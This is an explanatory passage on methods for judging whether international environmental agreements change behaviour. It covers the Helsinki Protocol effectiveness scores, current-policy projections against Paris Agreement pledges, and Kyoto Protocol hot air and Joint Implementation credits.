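When data are scarce or every state has joined, an analyst can ask experts what would have happened without the agreement. Helm and Sprinz did this for the Helsinki Protocol. In ten countries, interviewers put standard questions to at least one senior expert each from government, environmental groups and universities. A specialist in the wider air pollution regime answered the same questions for all 25 countries, and the researchers averaged the answers where they differed. They estimated that emissions would have fallen by 41 per cent without the regime. Emissions actually fell by 49 per cent, so the experts in effect credited the regime with 8 percentage points of the cut.

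Experts can account for a change of government or the closure of a particular factory, which a statistical model would probably miss. Helm and Sprinz say their experts allowed for the industrial collapse in Eastern Europe. But experts already know what happened, which may bias their estimates, and people who spent their careers on an agreement may overrate it. Interviewing several groups helps cancel out individual biases, but not a bias that all of them share. For the Sofia Protocol of 1988, which required parties to hold their nitrogen oxide emissions at the 1987 level, Helm and Sprinz had only one specialist's estimates and urged caution.

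Hovi and colleagues recommend a "minimal-rewrite rule", under which experts change as little of history as possible when they imagine that the agreement never existed. Experts can still reach different conclusions with this rule. Marc Levy had also assessed the effect of the sulphur regime country by country. Helm and Sprinz agreed with him that it was pronounced in Denmark and the Soviet Union, but disagreed about Spain and Portugal.

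### The effectiveness score

The size of an effect does not tell an analyst how much more an agreement could have achieved. Helm and Sprinz therefore combined the baseline with an estimate of the collective optimum, the cut that would be best for all the countries together:

effectiveness = (actual cut − baseline cut) ÷ (optimal cut − baseline cut).

A score of 0 means the agreement changed nothing, and 1 means it achieved everything it could. For sulphur, the actual cut was 49 per cent, the baseline 41 and the optimum 62. The regime therefore achieved 8 of a possible 21 percentage points, a score of about 0.38, or 0.39 with unrounded inputs. The score for nitrogen oxides was 0.31.

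| Country | Party to the Helsinki Protocol? | Baseline cut (%) | Actual cut (%) | Optimal cut (%) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulgaria | Yes | 30 | 31 | 73 | 0.01 |
| France | Yes | 65 | 66 | 80 | 0.08 |
| Denmark | Yes | 60 | 65 | 69 | 0.55 |
| United Kingdom | No | 29 | 35 | 71 | 0.14 |
| Portugal | No | −20 | −13 | −8 | 0.59 |

Negative figures are increases in emissions. France cut its emissions by more than twice what the protocol required, and Bulgaria only just met the target, yet the estimated effect was one point in each country. Portugal had not joined the protocol and its emissions rose, but it has the highest score in the table because the experts had expected a larger rise.

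Some scores are hard to believe. The former Yugoslavia gets the maximum score because its baseline assumed no cut and its emissions fell by 54 per cent. But the country had broken up in war by 1993, and that seems a more likely cause of the fall than an air pollution regime.

The optimum also depends on the baseline, although the two are separate terms in the formula. Helm and Sprinz had no reliable figures for the damage that sulphur did in each country, so they assumed that at the experts' baseline, each state's cost of a further cut equalled the damage avoided at home. They used the cost at that point to infer how much each government cared about the damage, then calculated the optimum from that, so an error in the baseline carries over into the optimum. Even with the optimum fixed at 62, a baseline of 37 would raise the score to 0.48 and a baseline of 45 would lower it to 0.24. The assumed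 relationship between pollution and damage matters as much. Helm and Sprinz assumed that damage rises with the square of the excess pollution. If it rises linearly, the optimum becomes 76 and the score falls to 0.24.

Young (2001), in *Inferences and Indices*, objected to both ends of the scale. He pointed out that a model of self-interested states may have several possible outcomes, with no way to tell which would have occurred. He also thought that such a model exaggerates what the regime adds, because it assumes too little cooperation outside the regime, and that it neglects population, technology and other forces. At the other end, people disagree about whether the optimum should be the greatest net economic benefit or a safe level of pollution. A score based on pollution alone ignores side effects, so a regime that did more harm than good overall could still score well.

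Hovi and colleagues conceded that models may have several outcomes and leave out important causes, but replied that every theory in political science is incomplete and that Young had not offered a better one. They rejected the charge that the baseline assumed no cooperation, because the experts had known how much governments were already cooperating. They answered criticism of the optimum by saying that any evaluation needs some standard and that the formula also works with other standards. Their main defence was that an imprecise baseline may still be good enough for comparisons. If an analyst makes roughly the same error before and after a change in a regime's rules, the two scores will still show whether the change helped.

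This defence does not help in judging whether a particular pledge had any effect, because a constant error in the baseline could account for all of a small apparent effect. It also fails when the errors differ between countries, as the scores for Yugoslavia and France suggest they may.

Young's *Determining Regime Effectiveness* (2003) maintained that both problems remained unsolved and rejected the argument that a faulty measure is better than none. *Regime Effectiveness and the Oslo-Potsdam Solution* (Hovi, Sprinz and Underdal, 2003) called the score imperfect but not fundamentally flawed, and added that most other methods show only whether a regime made a difference, not whether it solved the problem. An analyst who cares mainly about whether a regime made a difference can report the formula's numerator, 8 points in the sulphur case, and avoid the dispute over the optimum.

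### What the evaluations find together

Steven Hoffman, who led the tobacco study, also led the broadest review of such research, *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022). In an article for Democracy Without Borders, he writes that his team searched 11 databases over ten years and screened 24,096 records to find 224 quantitative evaluations of treaties. He told Nautilus (*Do international treaties work?*) that only about 82 of these reported their results in enough detail to be combined statistically. Unlike most treaties, those on trade and finance clearly did produce their intended effects. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman suggest that enforcement mechanisms could make other treaties more effective.

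The review also found that successful treaties seemed to work more through social pressure and changing norms than through slower legal processes. If so, a pledge without legal force could still have an effect. Some of a treaty's effect might also appear before it enters into force, and a researcher could mistake that for part of the earlier trend.

A review of this kind cannot correct faulty baselines in the studies it combines, and failing to detect an effect does not prove that there was none. In *The Effectiveness of International Environmental Regimes*, Breitmeier, Underdal and Young compared two large research projects and concluded, more favourably, that regimes clearly make a difference. Those projects relied heavily on specialists' assessments of individual regimes, which may partly explain the difference in findings.

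The estimates for the Helsinki Protocol differ just as much, even though they concern the same pollutant and much the same years.

| Baseline | Emissions compared with the baseline |
|---|---|
| The level in 1980 | 49% lower |
| Expert reconstruction (Helm and Sprinz) | About 14% lower |
| Non-members (Aakvik and Tjøtta) | About 22% lower, but possibly no lower at all |
| Non-members (Ringquist and Kostadinova) | No significant difference |

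The first two rows cover all 25 countries and the other two estimate the effect on parties alone, so the figures are only roughly comparable. The 14 per cent is the experts' 8 percentage points as a share of the 59 per cent of emissions that would have remained without the regime.

The central estimates from every method except the first imply that most of the fall in emissions would have happened without the protocol. However, these methods do not settle whether the protocol had an effect.

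## Comparing a pledge with current policy: the Paris Agreement

Although the Paris Agreement leaves analysts few non-members for comparison, they can still ask the narrower question of whether a government's existing policies would be enough to reach the target in its NDC. If so, the pledge requires no new policies. Analysts test this with a current-policy projection, a forecast of emissions if the government carries out its existing policies and adds none. They can do this years before the target date, when nobody knows whether the government will comply.

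*Progress of major emitters towards climate targets* (Dafnomilis, Hooijschuur and colleagues, 2025) compares projections with pledges for 25 large emitters, counting the European Union as one. These emitters produced about 80 per cent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions in 2023. The researchers work at PBL, the Dutch government's environmental assessment agency; the NewClimate Institute in Germany; and the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) in Austria.

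### How analysts project current policy

Dafnomilis and colleagues counted laws, executive orders and their equivalents as they stood in July 2025. They left out announced plans and strategies that had no policy instrument to carry them out. A national strategy to phase out coal, for example, would not change the projection until a law, tax or regulation backed it.

PBL uses IMAGE, a computer model of energy, land use and climate, to project emissions in a world with no additional climate policy, then subtracts the effect of the policies that governments have adopted. NewClimate starts from existing forecasts, such as those of the International Energy Agency, and adjusts them for individual policies, including cancelled ones. IIASA projects emissions from forests and farmland.

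Some governments have no policies that run as far as 2035, so PBL had to make assumptions about what would happen after 2030. It kept carbon prices at their 2030 level. It treated renewable energy targets for 2030 as minimums for later years, which the share of renewables could exceed if they became cheap enough.

All three institutes assume that governments carry out their policies in full. For land use, IIASA sets a carbon price in its model just high enough for each policy to succeed on time. Assuming full implementation favours governments that pass laws but enforce them badly. Deforestation in the Brazilian Amazon surged in the first half of 2025, mainly because of arson, illegal clearing and other crimes.

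The projection for a country is usually a range, because the institutes use different models and may count different policies. For the EU, the lower figure reflects laws adopted at EU level and the upper figure those adopted by member states. For Australia, the upper figure covers national policies. The lower figure adds more ambitious measures by Australian states and assumes that renewables will supply 82 per cent of the country's electricity by 2030. Australia's Climate Change Authority has warned that the country will miss this goal without more capacity. These ranges show how far a few calculations differ. They are not statistical margins of error, and actual emissions could easily fall outside them.

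A projection can also change without a change in policy. When PBL updated the energy data and technology costs in IMAGE, its projection for South Africa changed, even though the researchers had found no new policies there.

### Converting an NDC into tonnes

To compare a pledge with a projection, analysts have to express both in tonnes. Rhodium Group's *Rhodium Climate Outlook* sorts the 2030 pledges of the G20 economies into three types.

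Most G20 members set an absolute target, which is either a ceiling or a percentage cut from a past year's level. These are the easiest to convert. Canada has pledged to cut its emissions to 45 to 50 per cent below the 2005 level by 2035. The researchers' figures imply that it emitted about 750 million tonnes (Mt) in 2005, so its target is roughly 375 to 415 Mt. (All the amounts here are in carbon dioxide equivalent, which converts other greenhouse gases into the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming.)

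Indonesia, Mexico, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye pledged emissions cuts relative to a business-as-usual forecast. Türkiye's target for 2035 is 640 Mt, which it describes as 465 Mt below business as usual. This implies a forecast of 1,105 Mt and a cut of 42 per cent. A higher forecast would have made the same target look like a larger cut. Ethiopia's promised cut rose from 14 per cent for 2030 to 40.7 per cent for 2035, but it revised its forecast between the two pledges, so the percentages do not show how much harder the new target is.

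China and India set 2030 targets for emissions per unit of economic output. To convert these into tonnes, analysts have to forecast the size of each economy. If output doubles while emissions per unit fall by 40 per cent, total emissions rise by 20 per cent. China's 2035 pledge is a cut of 7 to 10 per cent from its peak, so analysts also have to estimate how high the peak will be. Each institute used the same assumptions about China's economy for the target as for the projection, so an error in the growth forecast would affect both.

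Some governments set both an unconditional target, which they promise to meet with their own resources, and a more ambitious conditional target, which depends on international support.

### The results for 25 large emitters

Dafnomilis and colleagues consider a country on track if its whole projected range is below its target, and off track if the whole range is above it. If the target falls inside the range, the country could be on track. They allow a margin of 1 to 2 per cent, which is why Morocco counts as on track for 2030. The table gives their results for unconditional targets, so it leaves out Egypt, which has only a conditional one. The 2035 column covers the 14 emitters that had submitted or announced a target by mid-October 2025.

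| Under policies already adopted | 2030 target | 2035 target |
|---|---|---|
| On track | Australia, Ethiopia, India, Indonesia, Iran, Morocco, Russia, Türkiye, Viet Nam | China, Russia, Türkiye |
| Could be on track | China, EU, Mexico, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, Thailand | Australia, EU, Morocco |
| Off track | Argentina, Brazil, Canada, Colombia, Japan, South Korea, United Arab Emirates, United Kingdom, United States | Brazil, Canada, Colombia, Ethiopia, Japan, United Arab Emirates, United Kingdom, United States |

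If these governments carried out only their existing policies, 9 to 15 of the 24 would meet their 2030 targets and 3 to 6 of the 14 would meet their 2035 targets, so the compliance rate would not be high for either year.

A country can be on track to meet its pledge while its emissions rise. The researchers project that emissions will grow by about 75 per cent between 2021 and 2035 in Viet Nam, which is clearly on track for 2030. Over the same years, emissions are likely to fall by 35 to 40 per cent in Japan, which is off track. Viet Nam's rising emissions do not make its pledge improper, because the Paris Agreement allows for differences in wealth and circumstances.

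Some of the targets are extremely loose. Russia and Iran could almost double their emissions per person from 2019 levels and still meet their 2030 targets. Russia measures its target against 1990, before its Soviet-era industry collapsed. India, Iran and Egypt are projected to meet even the targets they made conditional on international support without adopting any new policies.

China has pledged that by 2035 it will cut emissions from their peak, get more than 30 per cent of its energy from non-fossil sources and try to reach 3,600 gigawatts of wind and solar capacity. It has also said it will "strive to do better". Dafnomilis and colleagues project that existing policies will achieve all three targets, and conclude that the targets lead to no additional cuts.

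Analysts sometimes disagree about which countries are on track. Rhodium Group found five G20 members on track for 2030: Australia, China, Indonesia, Japan and Russia. Its list includes Japan, which Dafnomilis and colleagues consider off track, and omits India and Türkiye, which they consider on track. A verdict that depends on the choice of model is weak evidence about a single pledge, especially when the projection is close to the target.

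### Canada's shortfall

Canada emitted 755 Mt in 2019 and has pledged to reach 375 to 415 Mt in 2035. Dafnomilis and colleagues project that its existing policies will bring emissions down to between 485 and 595 Mt by then. Canada would need a further cut of 70 Mt (485 − 415) to get from the lower projection to the weaker end of the target, or 220 Mt (595 − 375) to get from the higher projection to the stricter end. Existing policies would therefore deliver between 42 and 79 per cent of the cut from 2019 that the pledge requires.

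The same calculation for other countries shows how much the demands of their pledges vary.

| Country and year | Projection (Mt) | Target (Mt) | Further cut needed (Mt) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina, 2030 | 430 | 355 | 75 |
| Australia, 2035 | 190–325 | 185–235 | 0–140 |
| Brazil, 2035 | 1,715–1,830 | 865–1,075 | 640–965 |
| Canada, 2035 | 485–595 | 375–415 | 70–220 |

Brazil would have to cut its projected emissions by at least a further 37 per cent. Australia may need no further cuts, or cuts of over 40 per cent, depending on which projection is right and which end of its target range it aims for.

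A shortfall can also grow because a government has weakened its policies. In 2025 Canada abolished its consumer carbon price and kept only the industrial one. Its emissions were projected to fall more slowly to 2030 than in the previous year's assessment, so meeting the same target required more new action. In the United States, the federal government repealed most of the climate funding in the Inflation Reduction Act and many environmental regulations. Dafnomilis and colleagues estimate that these repeals raised projected US emissions by about 1 billion tonnes in 2030 and 1.5 billion tonnes in 2035. The US pledge to cut emissions by 61 to 66 per cent from 2005 levels by 2035 therefore looks very demanding, but the president had already ordered the country's withdrawal from the agreement. Treating the large shortfall as a sign of ambition would give the government credit for a pledge it had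 abandoned.

### Which pledges ask for something new

The 2030 results are a poor guide to how demanding the pledges were when governments made them. If a government sets a hard target and then passes the laws needed to reach it, a later projection will show that the pledge requires no new policies. Australia wrote its 2030 target into law in 2022, introduced an efficiency standard for new cars and expanded its main scheme for renewable electricity. These policies may partly explain why the country is on track, although the researchers also lowered their projection because they now expect its forests and soils to absorb more carbon.

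Advances in technology can also make a target easier to meet. China reached its 2030 goal for wind and solar capacity by 2025. Solar and wind power have consistently grown faster than even the most optimistic forecasts since governments adopted the Paris Agreement, according to the summary of the United Nations Environment Programme's 2026 *Emissions Gap Report*, which Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026) reproduces at length. A target that looked difficult in 2020 may have become easy by 2025 without any change in the government's intentions.

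The 2035 targets are better evidence because most of these governments announced them within about a year of the July 2025 cut-off for policies, which left little time for new laws or cheaper technology to close any gap between target and policy. China, Russia and Türkiye chose targets that their existing policies would meet, while eight others chose targets that their policies would miss.

Rogelj (2026), a climate scientist and one of UNEP's lead authors, writes that the countries on track have typically set targets much weaker than current trends would deliver. The selection argument fits those countries well but fits the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan poorly, because their 2030 and 2035 targets all go beyond their existing policies. Ethiopia is comfortably on track for its unconditional 2030 target but off track for 2035, so a government that starts with an easy pledge may later make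 a harder one.

A government that makes a demanding pledge has not yet shown restraint. Britain, Canada and Japan may adopt further policies or miss their targets, and a government that expects no penalty for failure might promise more than it intends to do. Either way, the Paris Agreement as a whole does not fit the claim that governments promise only what they would do anyway and therefore comply. Some of its pledges are easy and likely to be kept, but others are demanding and so far unsupported by policy.

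Departures from the agreement can make the overall record look better. Dropping the United States from the 2030 count reduces the number of emitters off track from nine to eight and raises the share on track slightly, from 9 in 24 to 9 in 23, even though the remaining governments have done nothing differently.

### What the pledges add up to

UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report* compares projected warming under current policies with projected warming if governments met their pledges in full. Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026) gives the figures from the October 2026 edition, "The point of return". Current policies would lead to 2.8°C of warming by 2100, and meeting the latest pledges in full would still lead to 2.6°C. The earlier figures below come from UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025).

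| Edition | Current policies | Pledges met in full | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 3.1°C | 2.6–2.8°C | 0.3–0.5°C |
| 2025 | 2.8°C | 2.3–2.5°C | 0.3–0.5°C |
| 2026 | 2.8°C | 2.6°C | 0.2°C |

Between 2025 and 2026, the outlook under current policies stayed the same, but the outlook under full pledges worsened, which Rogelj attributes mainly to the US rollbacks. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025, Key Messages* (2025) had already warned that the US withdrawal would cancel about 0.1°C of progress. The improvement between 2024 and 2025 was also smaller than it looks. PBL's *UNEP Emissions Gap report 2025* (2025) attributes 0.1°C of it to changes in method, which can affect differences this small as much as a year of policy does.

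A global total can hide demanding pledges because easy ones offset them. Suppose two states would each emit 100 units under existing policies, and one sets a target of 80 while the other sets a target of 120. The targets add up to 200, the same as under current policy, so the pledges appear to require no further cuts. But the second state is unlikely to raise its emissions just because its target allows it to. Climate Action Tracker, a project led by NewClimate and another research institute, Climate Analytics, corrects for this by using the current-policy figure wherever a target is weaker. The total in this example is then 180.

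With this correction, Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) projects 2.7°C under current policies and 2.6°C if governments meet their 2030 and 2035 targets. The demanding pledges would therefore lower projected warming by only about 0.1°C beyond existing policy. UNEP used Climate Action Tracker's 2025 data, so the two estimates are not independent. Projections to 2100 depend heavily on what governments do after 2035. When Climate Action Tracker adds binding long-term targets, such as reaching net zero emissions by mid-century, its projection falls to 2.1°C.

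Estimates for 2035 require fewer assumptions. UNEP calculates that the new NDCs, which about two-thirds of countries have submitted, would cut global emissions by 11 to 15 per cent, or roughly 6 to 9 Gt, from the 2025 level of 58.4 Gt. Dafnomilis and colleagues project that the 25 large emitters alone will emit between 32.8 and 39.1 Gt in 2035 under current policies. This 6.3 Gt range of uncertainty about existing policies is about as large as the lower estimate of the promised cut.

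The pledges also fall far short of the collective goal. On UNEP's new benchmark path, warming peaks at 1.7 to 1.8°C and returns to 1.5°C by 2100. This requires cutting emissions by 45 per cent from 2025 levels by 2035. Even if governments also met their conditional targets, emissions in 2035 would be 16 Gt above that path. The gap would have been 25 Gt against the path UNEP used in 2025. Rogelj stresses that the smaller gap does not reflect progress, because UNEP replaced a path that years of delay had made unachievable with one that allows more warming.

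PBL's *The new NDCs for 2035* (June 2026) used a different benchmark for individual countries, a straight line to each G20 member's own net zero target. It found that eight of fourteen new pledges were consistent with that line. This tests whether two targets chosen by the same government are consistent with each other, but not whether meeting them would require new policies.

### Why current policy is not a no-agreement baseline

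Comparing a pledge with current policy measures how much new action the pledge requires. This can differ from the pledge's depth, because the agreement may already have influenced current policy.

Let P be the current-policy projection and, as before, let T be the target and B the emissions the state would have had without the agreement. Then

B − T = (B − P) + (P − T).

The left-hand term is the depth of the pledge. B − P is the difference the agreement has already made through adopted policies, and P − T is the new action the pledge still requires. Dafnomilis and colleagues estimate only P − T.

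Suppose a state would have emitted 95 units without the Paris Agreement. Because of the agreement, its government adopts a carbon tax that lowers projected emissions to 88, then pledges to emit no more than 90. P − T is −2, so an analyst would correctly report that the pledge requires no new cuts. But B − T is 5, and if emissions do fall to 88, the agreement will have reduced them by 7 units. The finding that China's 2035 targets require "no additional cuts" is therefore compatible with the agreement having had either a large or a negligible effect on China's earlier policies.

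PBL's starting projection, which assumes no additional climate policy, cannot serve as B either. Many governments had climate policies before 2015, and some would probably have adopted more without the Paris Agreement, for instance to reduce air pollution or fuel imports. A baseline without these policies would credit the agreement with all of them.

The choice of baseline matters only if the policies reduce emissions, and there is evidence that they do. UNEP's 2026 report drew on more than 220 evaluations of climate policies. EconoTimes' *UNEP Finds Electricity Policies Cut Emissions 9% as Pledges Lag* (2026) reports that, under the electricity policies in that review, emissions averaged 9 per cent below a baseline without them. To calculate B, an analyst would also need to know which of these policies governments would have adopted without the Paris Agreement, which a current-policy projection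 does not show.

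## Finding targets that were met by accident: the Kyoto Protocol

The first period of the Kyoto Protocol ran from 2008 to 2012, so analysts can compare its targets with final emissions instead of projections. Every state that took part for the whole period complied. Much of that success came from events before governments agreed the protocol in 1997. Most targets used 1990 as the base year, and Soviet bloc industries collapsed soon after, which cut emissions.

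### How the surplus arose

Each state with a target received one allowance for every tonne of greenhouse gas it could emit over the five years. Russia and Ukraine had promised only to stay at their 1990 level, so each received allowances for five times its 1990 emissions. But according to *Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?* (Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin, 2015), Russia was already emitting 39 per cent less than in 1990 when it signed the protocol. Surplus allowances that a state holds because its target was above what it was expected to emit anyway are known as hot air.

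Russia ended the period with about 5.7 billion unused allowances, or 34 per cent of its allocation. Ukraine's emissions averaged 42 per cent of their 1990 level, which left it with more than 2.5 billion unused allowances. Bulgaria, Hungary, Poland and Romania gained a further advantage by choosing base years before 1990, when their emissions were 15 to 17 per cent higher. Kollmuss and colleagues put the total surplus at 13 billion allowances, slightly more than all the members' combined emissions in one base year.

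### What negotiators could foresee

*The Kyoto Protocol Emission Allocations* (Victor, Nakicenovic and Victor, 2001) estimated the Russian and Ukrainian surplus under six scenarios for economic growth and energy technology. All six produced a surplus, even the one with rapid growth and heavy use of coal. The estimates ranged from 44 million to 4.1 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, and the highest came from the middle scenario, which expert reviewers thought the most likely. In that scenario the surplus was worth between $22 billion and $170 billion.

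Victor and colleagues submitted their article in 1999, so it does not show what negotiators had calculated in 1997. However, Morel and Shishlov (2014), in *Ex-post evaluation of the Kyoto Protocol*, report that negotiators knew about the surplus allowances, or "hot air", at the time and expected the United States to buy many of them. The size of the surplus was harder to predict. Earlier forecasts had underestimated the depth of the post-Soviet recession, and the actual surplus of Russia and Ukraine was about twice the highest estimate by Victor and colleagues, though that estimate covered only carbon dioxide from fossil fuels.

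Their figures also suggest why governments accepted such loose targets. In the middle scenario, North America's emissions would exceed its targets by 6.7 billion tonnes over the five years, and those of Western Europe and the rich Pacific countries would exceed theirs by just over 3 billion. Russia and Ukraine's surplus could cover less than half of this total, so the rich countries would still have had to make large cuts. Selling the surplus would have made compliance cheaper for the United States and given Russia and Ukraine a reason to join. The European Union opposed such sales because it feared they would undermine the protocol's main purpose.

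The United States withdrew its support in 2001, which removed the largest expected buyer. In the same scenario, the surplus now exceeded the total needs of the remaining rich countries. A later modelling study, *The cost of meeting the Kyoto Protocol*, likewise found that the remaining members could meet their joint target. Russia also gained bargaining power, because the protocol could not take effect without its ratification.

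Victor and colleagues expected Russia and Ukraine to leave once the surplus ran out, a prediction similar to Raustiala's about other environmental treaties. But Russia still had billions of unused allowances when it refused a target for the second period, from 2013 to 2020.

### Compliance without the surplus

Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen (2016), in *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol*, examined the 36 countries that participated fully in the first commitment period. Nine emitted more than their targets allowed, but the rules let them cover the excess with allowances or credits from elsewhere, so all 36 complied. Together, the 36 countries emitted 2.4 billion tonnes (Gt) a year less than their targets allowed.

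To see how much of this was hot air, Morel and Shishlov measured how far emissions in the formerly communist members had fallen between their base years and 1997, and found a drop of 2.2 Gt a year. Subtracting that amount from the members' joint target raised the required cut from 4 per cent to 22.5 per cent. The members had cut their emissions by 24 per cent, so they would have met even the stricter target. But without the credit the rules gave them for forests and other land, they would have missed it by 32 million tonnes.

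Shishlov and colleagues also estimated that the land rules contributed 0.4 Gt a year, and that including the United States and Canada would have reduced the margin by 1 Gt. They point out that none of these factors alone would have turned compliance into non-compliance. However, subtracting several at once does result in non-compliance.

| What the calculation removes or adds | Joint emissions compared with the target (Gt a year) |
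|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.4 below |
| Adds the United States and Canada | 1.4 below |
| Removes hot air | 0.2 below |
| Removes hot air, adds the United States and Canada | 0.8 above |
| The same, and removes the land rules | 1.2 above |

The last two rows probably overstate the shortfall, because they count what the United States and Canada emitted without being bound by a target. Both countries might have emitted less as committed members.

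The effect of the financial crisis is harder to separate out. Annual emissions in developed countries, including the United States and Canada, fell by 1.5 Gt between 2007 and 2009. Some of that fall would have happened anyway, and emissions may have recovered later in the period, so an analyst cannot just subtract 1.5 Gt from the members' result. But once hot air is removed, the members' margin is only 0.2 Gt a year, or less than 2 per cent of their base-year emissions. The crisis probably lowered their emissions by more than that, in which case they would have missed the stricter target without it.

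Canada's withdrawal improved the protocol's compliance record, because Canada was heading for a shortfall of 728 million allowances when it announced the decision in late 2011. The withdrawal took effect a year later. The government said staying would cost $14 billion. Morel and Shishlov calculate that at 2014 market prices, credits for the whole shortfall would have cost about $70 million to $80 million, though Canadian demand might have raised the price. By then there were so many spare allowances and credits that Canada could have complied very cheaply without reducing its emissions.

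### How surplus became credits

Governments could sell surplus allowances directly, but some buyers avoided countries with a lot of hot air. Some sellers therefore promised to spend the proceeds on cutting emissions. Estonia, which made such a promise, sold 72.6 million allowances for €388 million. Even so, governments sold less than 4 per cent of the total surplus.

Joint Implementation offered another way to sell surplus allowances. Under this Kyoto scheme, a project that cut emissions in one country with a target could earn credits for use in another country with a target. The host government had to cancel one allowance for every credit it issued, which was supposed to protect the overall limit even if a project didn't reduce emissions.

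Suppose a country has 100 allowances and expects to emit 100 tonnes. If it issues 10 credits for a project that doesn't cut emissions, it has 90 allowances left and must cut 10 tonnes elsewhere or buy replacements. A country that expects to emit only 60 tonnes can issue the same credits and still have 30 allowances to spare. The country that buys those credits then emits 10 tonnes more with no reduction elsewhere, and both countries comply.

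Kollmuss and colleagues found that more than 95 per cent of the credits came from countries that, before the period began, could have expected a large surplus. They also reviewed a random sample of 60 projects for additionality, meaning whether the cuts would have happened without the credits. They rated the claims implausible for 73 per cent of the credits in the sample and questionable for another 12 per cent, but acknowledge that these are their own judgements from limited public documents.

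Some claims also conflicted with national statistics. Ukraine's largest group of projects recovered coal from waste heaps to prevent fires. Their combined claims would mean that they had produced about 30 per cent of all the coal in Ukraine. An official at the Ukrainian agency in charge said it "did not make a big issue of additionality".

Kollmuss and colleagues estimate that the scheme allowed global emissions to be about 600 million tonnes higher than if countries had met their targets at home, assuming the sellers could never have used the cancelled allowances later. A large surplus doesn't always lead to bad credits. The researchers rated 70 per cent of Poland's credits as high quality despite its large surplus, compared with 97 per cent in Germany, which did not have a large surplus. They had serious concerns about more than 80 per cent of the credits from Russia and Ukraine.

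### Carrying the surplus forward

The protocol allowed states to keep unused allowances for later periods, so loose targets in the first period could have weakened those in the second. At a 2012 meeting in Doha, governments let states carry over their surplus but restricted its use. A state could use the old allowances only if its emissions exceeded its new target, and could trade only a small quantity of them. Russia had no new target, so it could neither use its surplus nor sell it to states that had one.

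Governments also tried to prevent new hot air. Ukraine had pledged to keep its emissions 24 per cent below the 1990 level, which would have let them rise by 81 per cent from their 2008–2010 average. The Doha rules cancelled any new allowances above that average, which tightened Ukraine's target to 58 per cent below the 1990 level. This rule compared a target with recent emissions, which the Paris rule of progression does not do. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan objected and suggested they might not take part.

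The EU and the United Kingdom comfortably beat their joint target for the second period (Air Pollution & Climate Secretariat, 2024), while Norway and Switzerland again relied on trading to meet theirs.

### Whether Kyoto changed emissions elsewhere

Hot air explains how Russia and Ukraine complied, but it doesn't show whether the protocol influenced Western members. Studies of that question have reached different conclusions.

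Aichele and Felbermayr (2012), in *Kyoto and the carbon footprint of nations*, estimated that Kyoto commitments cut domestic emissions by about 7 per cent. To deal with the selection effect, they used membership of the International Criminal Court to predict which states would take on a Kyoto target. This method works if court membership is otherwise unrelated to changes in emissions, which would not be the case if governments that support international courts also tend to adopt stricter environmental policies at home.

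They also found that the commitments did not lower countries' carbon footprints, which include emissions from making imported goods. The ratio of imported to domestic emissions rose by about 14 percentage points. In related work, Aichele and Felbermayr found that the carbon embodied in imports from countries without targets rose by about 8 per cent. They concluded that the protocol had at best no effect on world emissions. If they are right, an analyst who counted only domestic emissions would find a real effect on members' behaviour but miss that emissions from production elsewhere had cancelled it out.

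Almer and Winkler (2015), in *Analysing the Effectiveness of International Environmental Policies*, argued that the domestic effect was a statistical error. Emissions in countries without targets were already growing faster before 1997, so a simple comparison would show a widening gap even if Kyoto did nothing. They compared each of 15 Western countries with a weighted mix of other countries, or of US states, whose emissions had previously followed a similar path. None of the 15 showed a significant and lasting cut. The published version, *Analyzing the effectiveness of international environmental policies* (2017), reports "very little evidence" of a reduction among the major emitters.

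This is weaker evidence against a 7 per cent effect than it seems. In the comparison with other countries, France's 2010 emissions were 55 per cent above those of its synthetic counterpart, and even that difference was not statistically significant. A test that cannot distinguish a 55 per cent gap from chance would be very unlikely to detect a 7 per cent gap in a single country. The comparison with US states was more precise, but most of the significant differences it found were cases of members emitting more than expected. It is hard to see why Kyoto would have raised emissions, so the comparison probably failed to account for something else that affected them.

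Maamoun (2019), in *The Kyoto protocol*, used a related method to estimate the effect on all the ratifying countries together. Their emissions were about 7 per cent below the level expected without Kyoto. Pooling countries can reveal a modest average effect that is too small to detect in any one of them, but it does not remove errors that affect the whole comparison, such as leaving a change in technology or trade out of the model.

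Bayer and Aklin (2020), in *The European Union emissions trading system reduced CO2*, estimate that the EU's carbon market prevented about 1.2 billion tons of CO2 emissions between 2008 and 2016. It is unclear how much of that reduction was due to Kyoto. Morel and Shishlov believe the EU's Kyoto target encouraged it to create the market, but they note that the EU approved the market in 2003, when nobody knew whether the protocol would take effect.

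A modest domestic effect therefore seems more likely than none, but it would explain little of the compliance record. The 36 members' emissions ended up 24 per cent below the base-year level. If Kyoto lowered emissions by 7 per cent in all 36, they would have been about 19 per cent below that level without the protocol, and the joint target required a cut of only 4 per cent.

### Recomputing compliance without the shocks

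To apply the same test to any pledge, an analyst can estimate how much an unrelated shock changed the outcome, remove that amount, and check whether the state still complies. If the shock came before the pledge, the simplest way is to use the level at signing as the target's baseline. Russia's target was 100 per cent of its 1990 emissions, but it was emitting 61 per cent when it signed. Its later emissions averaged about 66 per cent, so it would have missed a target of staying at the signing level. Russia kept its pledge, but its compliance depended on the earlier collapse.

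When a shock comes after the pledge, the analyst should adjust the emissions figures for it and leave the target unchanged. The 2008 financial crisis made compliance easier, but governments could not have planned for it in 1997, so it is not evidence that they chose easy targets. Russia's surplus is evidence of an easy target, because its emissions had already fallen when the target was set.

An analyst who corrects for events that helped governments meet their targets must also correct for events that made the targets harder to meet. The Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011 erased nearly all the improvement in Japan's energy mix since 1990, so if the recession is removed from Japan's record, the accident should be too. The safest approach is to remove the shocks together as well as one at a time, because Kyoto's members pass most of the tests that remove one shock but fail some of those that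 combine them.

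## Testing whether an action is additional: carbon offsets

Kollmuss and colleagues had to judge Joint Implementation projects mainly from public documents. For some other carbon credits, researchers have compared projects with similar sites that earned no credits. These comparisons show how often actions that pass official additionality tests would have happened anyway.

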